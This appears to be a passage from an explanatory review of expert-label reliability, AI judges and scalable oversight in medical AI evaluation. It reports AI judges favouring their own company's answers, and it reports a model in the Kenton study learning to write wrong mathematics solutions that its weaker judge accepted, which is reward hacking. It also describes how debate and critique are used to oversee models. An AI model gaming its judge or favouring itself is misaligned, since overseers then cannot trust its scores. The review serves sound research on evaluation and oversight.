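| Meaning of 0.43 | Ceiling with one clinician | With the mean of two | With the mean of three |
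|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one clinician | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Reliability of two clinicians' average (the paper's definition) | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

It is also the 0.27, not the 0.43, that should be compared with the single-physician reliability of 0.38 calculated earlier for HealthBench.

The jury's 0.47 is the same type of ICC, with the jury's average treated as one rater and the clinicians' average as the other. It corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.31, less than half of the possible 0.66. The comparison also favoured the jury, because it was compared with the clinicians' average, while each clinician was compared with a single colleague. A clinician compared with the average of two others would have had an ICC of about 0.50, slightly above the jury's (author's calculations).

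With only 56 answers, none of these differences is reliable. The 95% confidence interval for the jury's ICC runs from 0.10 to 0.69. By the same reasoning, BERTScore, a program that measures how close a text's meaning is to a reference answer, also beat the clinicians, with an ICC of 0.44. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) still cites the jury as having beaten the agreement between clinicians.

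### Why matching human agreement is a low bar

Random error in clinicians' scores lowers the correlation between two clinicians more than the correlation between a clinician and a steady AI judge, because only one of the scores in the second comparison contains random error. If each clinician's reliability is ρ, two clinicians will correlate at ρ. A judge with no random error will correlate with either of them at t√ρ, where t is the true correlation, meaning the correlation if the clinician's scores had no random error either. The judge therefore correlates with a clinician more strongly than another clinician does whenever t is greater than √ρ, a threshold that falls as experts agree less with one another. With the MedHELM reliability of 0.27, a true correlation of 0.53 would be enough.

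A judge that passes this test is useful because it predicts the average clinician's opinion better than one clinician can. But the average of ten clinicians would correlate at 0.89 with the true scores (author's calculation), whereas a judge with a true correlation of 0.6 would stay at 0.6 however often the evaluator ran it.

This may partly explain a result in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026). An AI jury's scores correlated with the main expert panel's at 0.68 for diagnosis and 0.52 for safety, while the correlations for a second expert panel were only 0.40 and 0.29. But the second panel scored only 30 cases, so the 95% interval around its 0.40 runs from about 0.05 to 0.66 (author's calculation).

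An AI judge can also agree with experts about as well as they agree with one another, yet be consistently too lenient or too harsh. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes AI judges as "human-like" if their kappa with human annotators is close to the annotators' average with one another, which was 0.80. Suppose an expert passes 70 of 100 answers and fails 30. A second expert disagrees on ten of the 100, five in each direction. An AI judge also disagrees on ten, but always by passing an answer that the first expert failed. Kappa with the first expert is 0.76 for the second expert and 0.74 for the judge, but the judge passes ten of the 30 failed answers, twice as many as the second expert, and reports a pass rate of 80% instead of 70% (author's calculations, with invented counts). MedHELM could not have detected such leniency, because Bedi and colleagues rescaled each rater's scores to the same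 average before comparing them.

### Lenient judges and missing information

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, July 2026) tested directly for leniency. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four AI models reply. A good reply would admit that information was missing, qualify its advice or ask a question. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written each one or what the AI judges had decided.

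One clinician approved 52% of the 50 replies and the other approved 70%. The table shows how the AI judges compared, alone and under three rules for pooling their votes.

| Judge or rule | Replies approved | Kappa with the stricter clinician | Kappa with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
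| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of four approve | 82% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three approve | 70% | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four approve | 62% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

All four AI judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The two clinicians agreed on 74% of replies (kappa 0.47), so how lenient the judges look depends heavily on which clinician sets the standard.

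The deletions may also have exaggerated the gap. Of the 33 different shortened messages behind the 50 replies, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, and 14 could still be answered. When the message was cut mid-word, the judges' approval rate was 27 percentage points higher than that of the majority of the three physicians. When the message ended naturally, the gap was 4 points, though this covers only 12 replies. The physicians may have expected a model to ask about an obviously broken message, regardless of which medical facts were missing.

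Pooling the judges gave no better agreement with either clinician than using the best single judge. Requiring all four to approve a reply matched the stricter clinician's judgments about as well as Grok alone did, probably because this rule approved fewer replies. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and Afrasyab treats this comparison as exploratory.

Pooling may have helped so little because the judges often made the same mistakes. The stricter clinician rejected 24 replies, of which the four judges approved 17, 16, 12 and 9. If their approvals had been independent, all four would have approved about two of the 24, but all four approved eight (author's calculation).

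GPT-5.5 also approved 86% of its own replies, while the other judges approved 70% of them on average. This is partly because GPT-5.5 was more lenient in general. After adjusting for leniency, Afrasyab found that judges still tended to favour models from their own company (p = 0.04), although the effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not significant. The choice of judge also changed the models' ranking. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies as overconfident, which put it second of the four models, while the other three judges rated 30% of them as overconfident.

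### Mistakes that AI judges share

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured shared mistakes on a larger scale. It compared three language models from different companies with Jev, a much cheaper judge that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict. All four judged 5,003 pairs of text and criterion that people had already labelled. When Jev was confident but contradicted the human label, the language models gave the same verdict as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

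Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the labels. If a human rater was wrong, every judge that got the answer right would appear to have made the same mistake. For most of the datasets, the judges also worked from criteria that Rao and Callison-Burch had rewritten, while the human raters had used the original instructions. Only one of the nine datasets had labels from doctors.

Referring Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of the three language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds for referral. We therefore can't assume that a second AI judge will catch what the first one missed, the way a second doctor sometimes does.

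Combining AI judges also did little to improve their agreement with physicians in a medical study by Feng and colleagues, who had three AI models complete the same blinded comparisons as the physicians. The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best but not on the order of the others. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which tended to favour its own answers. It was −0.07 for an ensemble of judges.

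These figures probably understate how well the judges did. Four systems form only six pairs, so swapping two adjacent systems in the ranking lowers tau by 0.33. The physicians barely separated Gemini from Claude on accuracy, so even a perfect judge could easily have put those two in the opposite order.

Choosing a jury of AI judges for each case may work better than averaging all of them. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a plain average did worse on one task than the best single judge (0.58 against 0.63), but a jury chosen for each case did better than either. The best judge also changed with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest at checking whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the weakest at checking whether it was complete.

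### Checking each criterion separately

Two papers published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026 also found that AI judges' ratings differ from clinicians'. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. Shi, Li, Yang and colleagues compared ratings from more than 400 physicians with those of matched AI evaluators and found substantial differences (*Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases*). Williams, Rutunda, Nzabakira and Mateen compared five AI judges with clinicians on eleven criteria (*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-judge*). The best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some criteria, and combining judges improved agreement only slightly.

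Bokov and colleagues conclude that evaluators should check an AI judge against physicians separately for each criterion. They tuned a judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to match six physicians who had scored AI-written second opinions from 0 to 3. In the validation cases, its average error varied by criterion, from 0.50 points for the management plan to 1.07 for safety and 1.67 for the final conclusion. Scoring every conclusion 1.5 would have given an average error of at most 1.5 points, though the reported 1.67 may include penalties for missing scores.

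The validation errors are also consistent with averages over only six or nine physician ratings per criterion, with the judge run three times on each (author's inference from the published fractions). Bokov and colleagues still used the judge to score 3,040 reports by eight models. They identified the final conclusion as the models' main weakness, but this was the criterion on which the judge matched the physicians least well.

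### Scoring with a patient-specific rubric

A detailed rubric can change an AI judge's scores more than the choice of judge does. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making*, Baek, Hur and Kim (2026) had four open models recommend drug treatment for 16 fictional patients with type 2 diabetes. Each model wrote one recommendation from the patient's details alone and another with reference documents. The same four models scored every recommendation on seven questions, with and without a rubric listing what a good answer for that patient should contain. Three senior diabetologists had checked the rubrics.

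The average score on each question was between 74 and 78 out of 100 without a rubric, and between 27 and 66 with one. The rubric also widened the gap between recommendations written with and without documents, from 10–17 points to 20–72.

The largest drop, almost 50 points, was on whether a treatment met the reimbursement rules of South Korea's health insurance. A judge that lacks information about these rules can check only whether the answer sounds plausible. The smallest drop, about 8 points, was on whether the treatment was suitable given the patient's other illnesses. The models probably had much more training data on that subject.

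The rubric also reversed the judges' ranking of the two models. They scored Gemma-4's recommendations above Qwen-3.5's on all seven questions without the rubric, but below Qwen-3.5's with it. Telling the judges to be strict instead of lenient lowered their scores by only 1 to 4 points without a rubric and by 4 to 8 points with one, so a general instruction could not replace specific criteria.

These results don't show that the rubric made the scores more accurate, because Baek and colleagues did not compare the scores with clinicians' ratings. The documents and the rubrics probably drew on similar guidelines, in which case part of the wider gap would result from the study's design. The scoring format also changed, from a single number between 0 and 100 without a rubric to 0, 1 or 2 points for each element with one. The rubric also made one judge, Nemotron, less consistent, raising the standard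 deviation of its scores across repeated runs from 5.7 to 12.6 points.

### Statistics that describe the answers

An evaluator without expert labels might try to assess an AI judge from the judge's verdicts alone. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that three statistics sometimes used for this purpose can't isolate the judge's contribution.

Zhu used prepared sentences to assemble 210 short answers to science questions, so the correct verdict on each line of a ten-line checklist was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer contained the point on each line. It returned usable output for 180 answers, and 4.72% of its verdicts on those were wrong.

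One of the statistics is the Kuder-Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, which is Cronbach's alpha for yes-or-no items:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total scores)

In the KR-20 formula, K is the number of checklist lines and p is the share of answers that satisfy a given line. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A scorer that made no mistakes would therefore get almost the same value as the judge, so the low value is not evidence that the judge is unreliable.

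KR-20 measures whether answers that satisfy one line tend to satisfy the others. It is high when some answers satisfy nearly every line and others almost none, and close to zero when every answer has the same chance of satisfying each line, even with a perfect judge. In Zhu's simulations, changing the mix of answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 while the judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%.

The values 0.522 and 0.523 are nearly identical partly by coincidence. Independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors clustered within particular answers and questions, which raised it again. A judge that is wrong about an answer as a whole can therefore look more reliable than one whose errors are scattered.

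The second statistic is the dependability index for a threshold, written Φ(λ), where λ is the pass mark. Leaving out a small correction for sampling, it is

Φ(λ) = [σ²(true) + (mean − λ)²] / [σ²(true) + (mean − λ)² + absolute error variance]

For the correct verdicts, the mean score was 5.51 out of 10, the true variance about 2.44 and the error variance about 2.23. With a pass mark of 5, the index is (2.44 + 0.26) / (2.44 + 0.26 + 2.23) = 0.55 (author's calculation; Zhu's exact figure is 0.54). Although these verdicts contain no scoring errors, there is error variance because the index treats the ten lines as a sample from a larger set, and a different ten would have given each answer a somewhat different score.

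The index therefore estimates how dependably the scores measure an answer's distance from the pass mark across different samples of checklist lines, not how often the judge makes the right decision. At a pass mark of 5, the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right for 92.8% of answers, while its index was 0.60. Moving the pass mark to 4, further from the average score, raises the index for the error-free verdicts to 0.68 without changing the scoring.

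The third statistic, Livingston-Lewis accuracy, also treats the checklist lines as a sample, and the error-free verdicts score only 0.75 to 0.85 on it. It is therefore not the share of correct decisions, although it looks more like that share than the first two statistics do.

Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects a point. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so almost all its errors were wrong acceptances. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer can see which lines to rewrite. The exact rates apply to one small model and an artificial task. In medicine, error rates measured against doctors' labels would also include the doctors' errors. Without labels, an evaluator can still test how stable the judge's verdicts are by rewording its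 instructions, but this doesn't show whether the verdicts are accurate.

### Combining AI ratings with a smaller expert sample

Many evaluators collect expert ratings to validate an AI judge, then discard them and rely on the judge alone. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes keeping the expert ratings and using them to correct the judge's average. If every answer has the same chance of expert review, the method comes down to four steps:

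1. The AI judge scores all N answers.
2. The evaluator picks n of the answers at random, and experts score those.
3. The evaluator averages the AI scores over all N answers.
4. The evaluator works out how much higher or lower the experts scored than the AI on the n answers, on average, and adds that difference to the AI average.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the judge gives 2,000 answers an average score of 4.2 out of 5. Experts then score 100 of those answers, chosen at random, and their scores average 0.4 points lower than the judge's on the same answers. Subtracting 0.4 gives an estimate of 3.8 for all 2,000. This corrects for the judge's leniency, but only if the sample is random. If the experts review only easy answers, on which they and the judge agree, the correction will be too small.

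The number of expert ratings needed depends on how well the AI scores predict them. Let n* be the number of ratings the evaluator would need without an AI judge, and R² the share of the variance in expert ratings that the AI scores predict. Rearranging Kim's variance formula gives

n = n*(1 − R²) / (1 − R² × n*/N)

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. With AI scores for 2,000 answers, the evaluator needs 65 expert ratings. With AI scores for only 400, the formula gives 93. However many answers the AI scores, the number of expert ratings, n, can't fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here.

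Attenuation limits these savings because R², as a squared correlation, can't exceed the reliability of the expert ratings. With the single-clinician reliability of 0.27 from MedHELM, an evaluator would still need at least 146 of the 200 ratings even if the judge were perfect. With the 0.38 from HealthBench, the minimum is 124 (author's calculations). An AI judge can therefore replace the fewest ratings where experts disagree most, which is also where evaluators would most like to save expert time.

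A small pilot can also overestimate R². If an evaluator plans for an R² of 0.70 and collects 65 ratings, but the true value is 0.50, the result will be only as precise as one from 126 expert ratings instead of the planned 200 (author's calculation). Kim suggests planning with a conservatively low R².

Evaluators can reduce the number of expert ratings a little further by sampling more of the answers whose ratings the judge predicts poorly. In another of Kim's examples, the judge scores 1,000 answers, with an R² of 0.8 for half of them and 0.3 for the other half. The best design uses 94 expert ratings, 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Sampling both halves equally would take about 101 (author's calculation). With unequal sampling, the evaluator must weight each expert correction by the inverse of that answer's chance of selection.

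Kim's method assumes that expert ratings are the gold standard and that each sampled answer has one rater. It therefore estimates the average score that experts would have given, including any bias they share. Evaluators should divide the sample among many doctors so that one harsh doctor doesn't shift the whole estimate.

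## Training and overseeing AI with unreliable expert labels

A mistake in a benchmark label distorts a score, but a mistake in a training label can change how an AI system behaves. When doctors choose between two answers, A and B, developers usually train the reward model on the assumption (known as the Bradley-Terry model) that

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives the two answers. The AI system then learns from these scores, mostly on questions no doctor has read. What happens to a doctor's mistake along the way depends on whether it was a random slip, a bias that other doctors share, or a difference in standards.

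### From label to behaviour

Suppose doctors accidentally pick the answer they don't prefer in a share f of comparisons. If careful doctors would prefer answer A 70% of the time and f is 10%, A wins 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 66% of the time. Its lead over an even split falls from 20 to 16 percentage points, which is the original lead multiplied by 1 − 2f. To estimate the original lead as precisely as if there were no slips, the developer needs at least 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many comparisons. That is about 1.6 times as many with 10% slips, 2.8 times with 20% and 6.3 times with 30%, while no number is enough with 50% (author's calculations).

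If experts' errors are independent and equally common in both directions, and each case has one correct label, then (1 − 2f)² = 2a − 1, where f is the share of labels an expert gets wrong and a is the share of cases on which two experts agree. The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2f)², so the clinicians who agreed on 71% to 77% of ChatGPT's answers about mental health would have to supply about 1.9 to 2.4 times as many labels as clinicians who made no errors (author's calculation).

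Collecting more labels doesn't reduce a bias that raters share. In the earlier example, quality had a variance of 1 and the raters' preference for longer answers added 0.5. Suppose a reward model learns these scores perfectly, and the developer generates 64 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. On average, that answer is 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one but 1.35 standard deviations longer (author's calculation, assuming normal distributions). Further training on the same reward would make answers even longer.

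When experts apply conflicting standards, training on their averaged labels can turn a modest majority's preference into a nearly universal rule, even though Jafari and colleagues describe such labels as "arithmetic compromises". Suppose 60% of psychiatrists prefer an answer with a disclaimer and 40% prefer the same answer without one. The reward model learns a difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favour of the disclaimer. Developers usually penalise a system for moving far from its original behaviour. Under the standard form of this penalty, training multiplies the odds of a disclaimer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. If the system originally gave disclaimers half the time and β is 0.1, it will end up giving them 98% of the time (author's calculation). If the psychiatrists were evenly split, the disclaimer would not affect the reward, and incidental features of the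 answers would determine which ones training favoured.

### Experiments with corrupted preferences

Jafari and colleagues cite simulations in which even low levels of random noise badly damaged reward models. Two newer experiments found smaller losses, at least in accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.843 on a standard test after training on the original labels, 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random, and 0.757 when half were. Some random labels are correct by chance, so randomising a share of the labels adds fewer errors than reversing the same share.

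Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. With 10% reversed, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, although its preference changed on 11% of pairs. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers, while a larger model's gap halved at 33%. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, but the reward model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

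Which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, the reward model lost nearly all its signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest difference left it mostly intact. This is a problem for expert feedback because experts probably differ most on close comparisons. *CleanRM* (2026) makes a similar point about noise that varies from case to case, and proposes using a few carefully checked labels to correct many unreliable ones. If a developer can afford only a few second opinions, it makes sense to get them on the close pairs.

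Wu's "clean" reward model was itself trained on doubtful labels, which weakens the measurements. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the preferences in HH-RLHF are noisy. If 39% of the test labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model could match only 61% of them. Wu's smaller model matched more than 61% of the test labels with up to 30% of its training labels reversed. So either the estimate is too high or many of the errors follow patterns that a model can learn (author's inference, assuming Wu's test labels were of similar quality).

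Wu also tested whether people notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty online workers compared pairs of AI answers, and in 200 cases the next page showed them the answer they had rejected and asked why they preferred it. They missed 91% of the swaps and often wrote a justification for the answer they had rejected. The workers were not experts, so the figure may not apply to doctors, but it is a reason to be wary of treating a written explanation as proof of considered judgment.

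### Wrong answers as training targets

Developers can also reward a model for matching a reference answer. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that wrong reference answers make this training less effective. Earlier studies had reported that it works almost as well when all the answers are wrong, but when Zhu and Kang rechecked the dataset behind one such claim, they removed 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers, mostly because they were actually right. Training on the remaining wrong answers reduced accuracy on a mathematics test by 9.0% compared with clean data. In an experiment that varied the share of wrong answers, the loss grew from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. None of the five improved training methods they tried made up for the errors.

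Those wrong answers came from an AI model. Zhu and Kang also studied human mistakes in a dataset that pairs questions with database queries. They found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples. Models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

A medical experiment gives a similar result. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, studied MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in which models calculate risk scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had extracted the facts behind the original labels, so the errors in them are not purely expert mistakes. The researchers trained one copy of a model on the original labels and another on labels that newer AI agents had recalculated. On 50 cases labelled by physicians, the copy trained on recalculated labels was right 51.9%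 of the time and the other 38.4%. This 13.5-point gap overstates the benefit on ordinary cases, because the researchers picked those 50 for having the most disagreement between the two sets of labels. The gap was 8.7 points on a larger set, but the recalculated labels also served as the answer key there.

A consistent flaw in the source of the reward does more harm the longer training continues. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. The judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Without the correct answers, which the researchers had but didn't use in training, nobody could have told when to stop. Kenton and colleagues expect the same problem when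 people supervise AI systems slightly more capable than themselves.

### How researchers test oversight methods

Scalable oversight is meant to help when judges are unreliable. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In critique, one system looks for faults in another's answer. In assisted judging, a person questions an AI system or uses its advice before deciding.

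To test a method, researchers choose questions to which experts know the answers, hide the answers from a less knowledgeable judge, and see whether the method makes the judge more accurate. In training, Kenton and colleagues had a critic argue against each solution before the judge voted. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the correct answers themselves determined the reward. More importantly, it didn't decline afterwards. But the critic needed a word limit. In early trials without one, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because longer critiques swayed the judge.

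*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems that software can mark. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so longer exchanges may not be worthwhile.

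Evidence from human judges is thinner. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked lay people about unfamiliar technologies before and after they read a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single AI system arguing for one answer produced no gain. The researchers first asked about the judges' existing beliefs and balanced the groups so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 47% to 67% for their accuracy (author's calculation). Debate corrected some false beliefs, but because the interval includes 50%, the result doesn't establish that people did better than chance after reading a debate.

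A judge can also reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. Suppose a treatment plan contains a fatal dose and a judge rejects it for being badly organised. The verdict would be marked correct against an ordinary answer key, although the judge would have approved a tidier plan with the same dose. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) therefore had experts mark where the error is in long solutions, including medical ones.

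### The Modulo Research study

A separate problem is that people tend to trust a system they know is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, a Modulo Research study presented at the AAAI conference, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got a list of AI-written questions to guide their research.

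The guidance made no significant difference. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who skipped the research and accepted every answer would have done at least as well.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers on average, even when the answers were wrong, though confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Many participants treated a failure to find a contradiction as confirmation. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Experts who reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 got wrong thought that only 39% of it was likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

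Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with an AI system had outperformed both the system and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who got the answer right had exchanged fewer messages with the system than those who got it wrong. Harder questions probably prompt longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking to the system did harm. The result fits a simple strategy of answering when you know and deferring to the AI when you don't. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and defers to a system that is right on 75% of the rest will score 82.5% without catching any AI errors (author's calculation). The advantage disappears once the system can correctly answer every question the person can.

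GPT-4 is long out of date, and the participants were not experts, so doctors checking answers in their own field may resist this bias better. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any oversight method with a single adviser that argues for the answer it considers right. Elasky and colleagues made that comparison with AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, the adviser argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time, which made it easier for debate to do better than the adviser.

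### When the answer key is wrong

All these tests assume that the key is right. Suppose a yes-or-no key is wrong on 15% of questions, independently of the system being tested. A system with true accuracy t gets credit when both it and the key are right, and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = 0.85t + 0.15(1 − t) = 0.15 + 0.70t

Suppose expert labels on yes-or-no questions are right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent of the AI system's. Scored against those labels, a system that is right 85% of the time will score 74.5%, and one that is right 95% of the time will score 81.5%, so a ten-point difference in accuracy shrinks to seven points in the scores. A perfect system will score 85%.

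If both systems answer the same questions, an evaluator needs about 2.1 times as many questions to detect the difference (about 290 instead of 140). Only questions on which the systems disagree help show which is better, and the answer key now marks the wrong system as correct on 15% of those. If each system answers its own set, the number needed rises about fourfold, from 140 to 550 per system (author's calculations, assuming an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level and systems whose errors are independent).

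With enough questions, an evaluator using this key would still rank the systems correctly, unless the systems make the same mistakes as the key. They might do so after learning from the same experts. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which each system's errors overlap with the key's as much as possible (author's calculations).

| True accuracy | Score if errors are independent | Score if errors overlap fully |
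|---|---|---|
| 85% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 90% |
| 100% | 85% | 85% |

The ranking in the last column is the reverse of the true one, and extra questions would only make an evaluator more confident in it. Much less overlap between a system's errors and the key's can also produce a wrong ranking. If the 95% system's errors are independent of the key's, the 85% system will score higher against the key once 38% of its own errors fall on questions where the key is wrong, compared with the 15% expected by chance (author's calculation). An oversight method can also score higher by helping a judge agree with an expert's mistake.

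### Errors in expert-written keys

The error rate for difficult questions can be higher than 15%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update addressed errors in 42% of the problems in a benchmark that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. AI models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the checked version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the problem or the answer had been wrong. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because AI models helped to check answers and propose corrections. But an independent review by the research company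 FutureHouse also found many errors. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

Hard benchmarks can also contain more errors because researchers select questions that AI models fail. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and the models answer 80% of the other questions correctly but never match a wrong key. If the organisers keep only the questions the models fail, 21% of the benchmark will have a wrong key (author's calculation). *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) similarly found that, in a collection of difficult images, 42% to 48% of apparent errors by the five most accurate models were on images that the audit flagged as mislabelled.

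*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in older test sets had spread to newer ones that reused their data without checking it. In MedCalc-Bench, at least 27% of the test labels were probably wrong or impossible to calculate, and Ye and colleagues found that scoring against the original labels understated leading models' accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points.

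AI models can help find such errors, but they are less reliable when they make the same errors themselves. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a collection of scanned documents in which many of the wrong labels followed a consistent pattern. A common method of finding wrong labels is to train a model on all the labels and flag those to which the model assigns a low probability. This method caught only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels, because the model had learned the pattern. Using a panel of different models may not help either. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their test of shared mistakes with stronger AI judges. The panel's middle verdict still matched the cheaper judge's confident error in 82 of 83 cases, though some of the labels in those cases may themselves have been wrong.

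### Alternatives to expert labels

Given these error rates, developers have good reason to use a direct check wherever one exists. A proof checker, for example, isn't affected by fatigue or a bias towards long answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 open mathematical problems by requiring a proof that the program Lean can verify, so no expert needs to know the answer. When proofs are in ordinary prose, experts have to read them. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test of this kind, in which the graders met for two days and some answers were hard to mark as a pass or a fail.

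Formal checks still require experts, because someone must confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. AI translated 18 of the 68 problems into Lean, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* warns that errors may remain and says the organisation is seeking further expert review. MedCalc-Bench used computer code to calculate its scores, and one script counted part of a coma scale twice. The code gave the same wrong result every time, so a reliability test would not have detected the error.

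Outcomes are the most relevant evidence in medicine because advice is meant to help patients. But they arrive late and depend on many things besides the advice. A trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in hospital readmissions from 10% to 9% (author's calculation). Such a trial may be worthwhile before a health system adopts a tool, but no developer could run one for every version of a model.

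Asking experts to verify parts of an answer is often a practical compromise. A doctor may be unsure whether a whole treatment plan is good but can look up whether a dose is safe for a patient with a given kidney function. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tested this approach on mathematical proofs. Checking each error that an AI model claimed to have found, instead of trusting every criticism of a wrong solution, produced a validator that caught 89.6% of invalid solutions on one test, up from 84.8%. The gains on two other tests were 0.6 and 2.3 percentage points. Experts still have to decide whether anything important is missing from the answer as a whole.

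### When the AI is better than the raters

AI may already be a better judge than experts in some tasks. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system that takes patients' histories and prepares its findings for a physician to review. On most rating scales, the system outperformed both primary care physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

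Suppose an AI system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and an expert answers 85% correctly, with independent errors. They will disagree on 18.5% of questions, and the AI will be right in 77% of those disputes. An overseer who always sides with the expert will reduce accuracy from 95% to 85%. Sending the disputes to a reviewer helps only if the reviewer settles more than 77% of them correctly. The reviewer therefore needs something the expert lacked, such as a test result, a source to check or a critique that points to a specific step. Nobody would review the 0.75% of questions on which the AI and the expert are both wrong, because they give the same answer (author's calculations).

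Planting known errors, as described earlier, can also show how many errors expert reviewers still catch. If 5% of a system's answers contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of the planted ones, their review should reduce the serious error rate among approved answers to about 2% (author's calculation, ignoring false alarms). This estimate will be too optimistic if the system's own errors are harder to spot than the planted ones.
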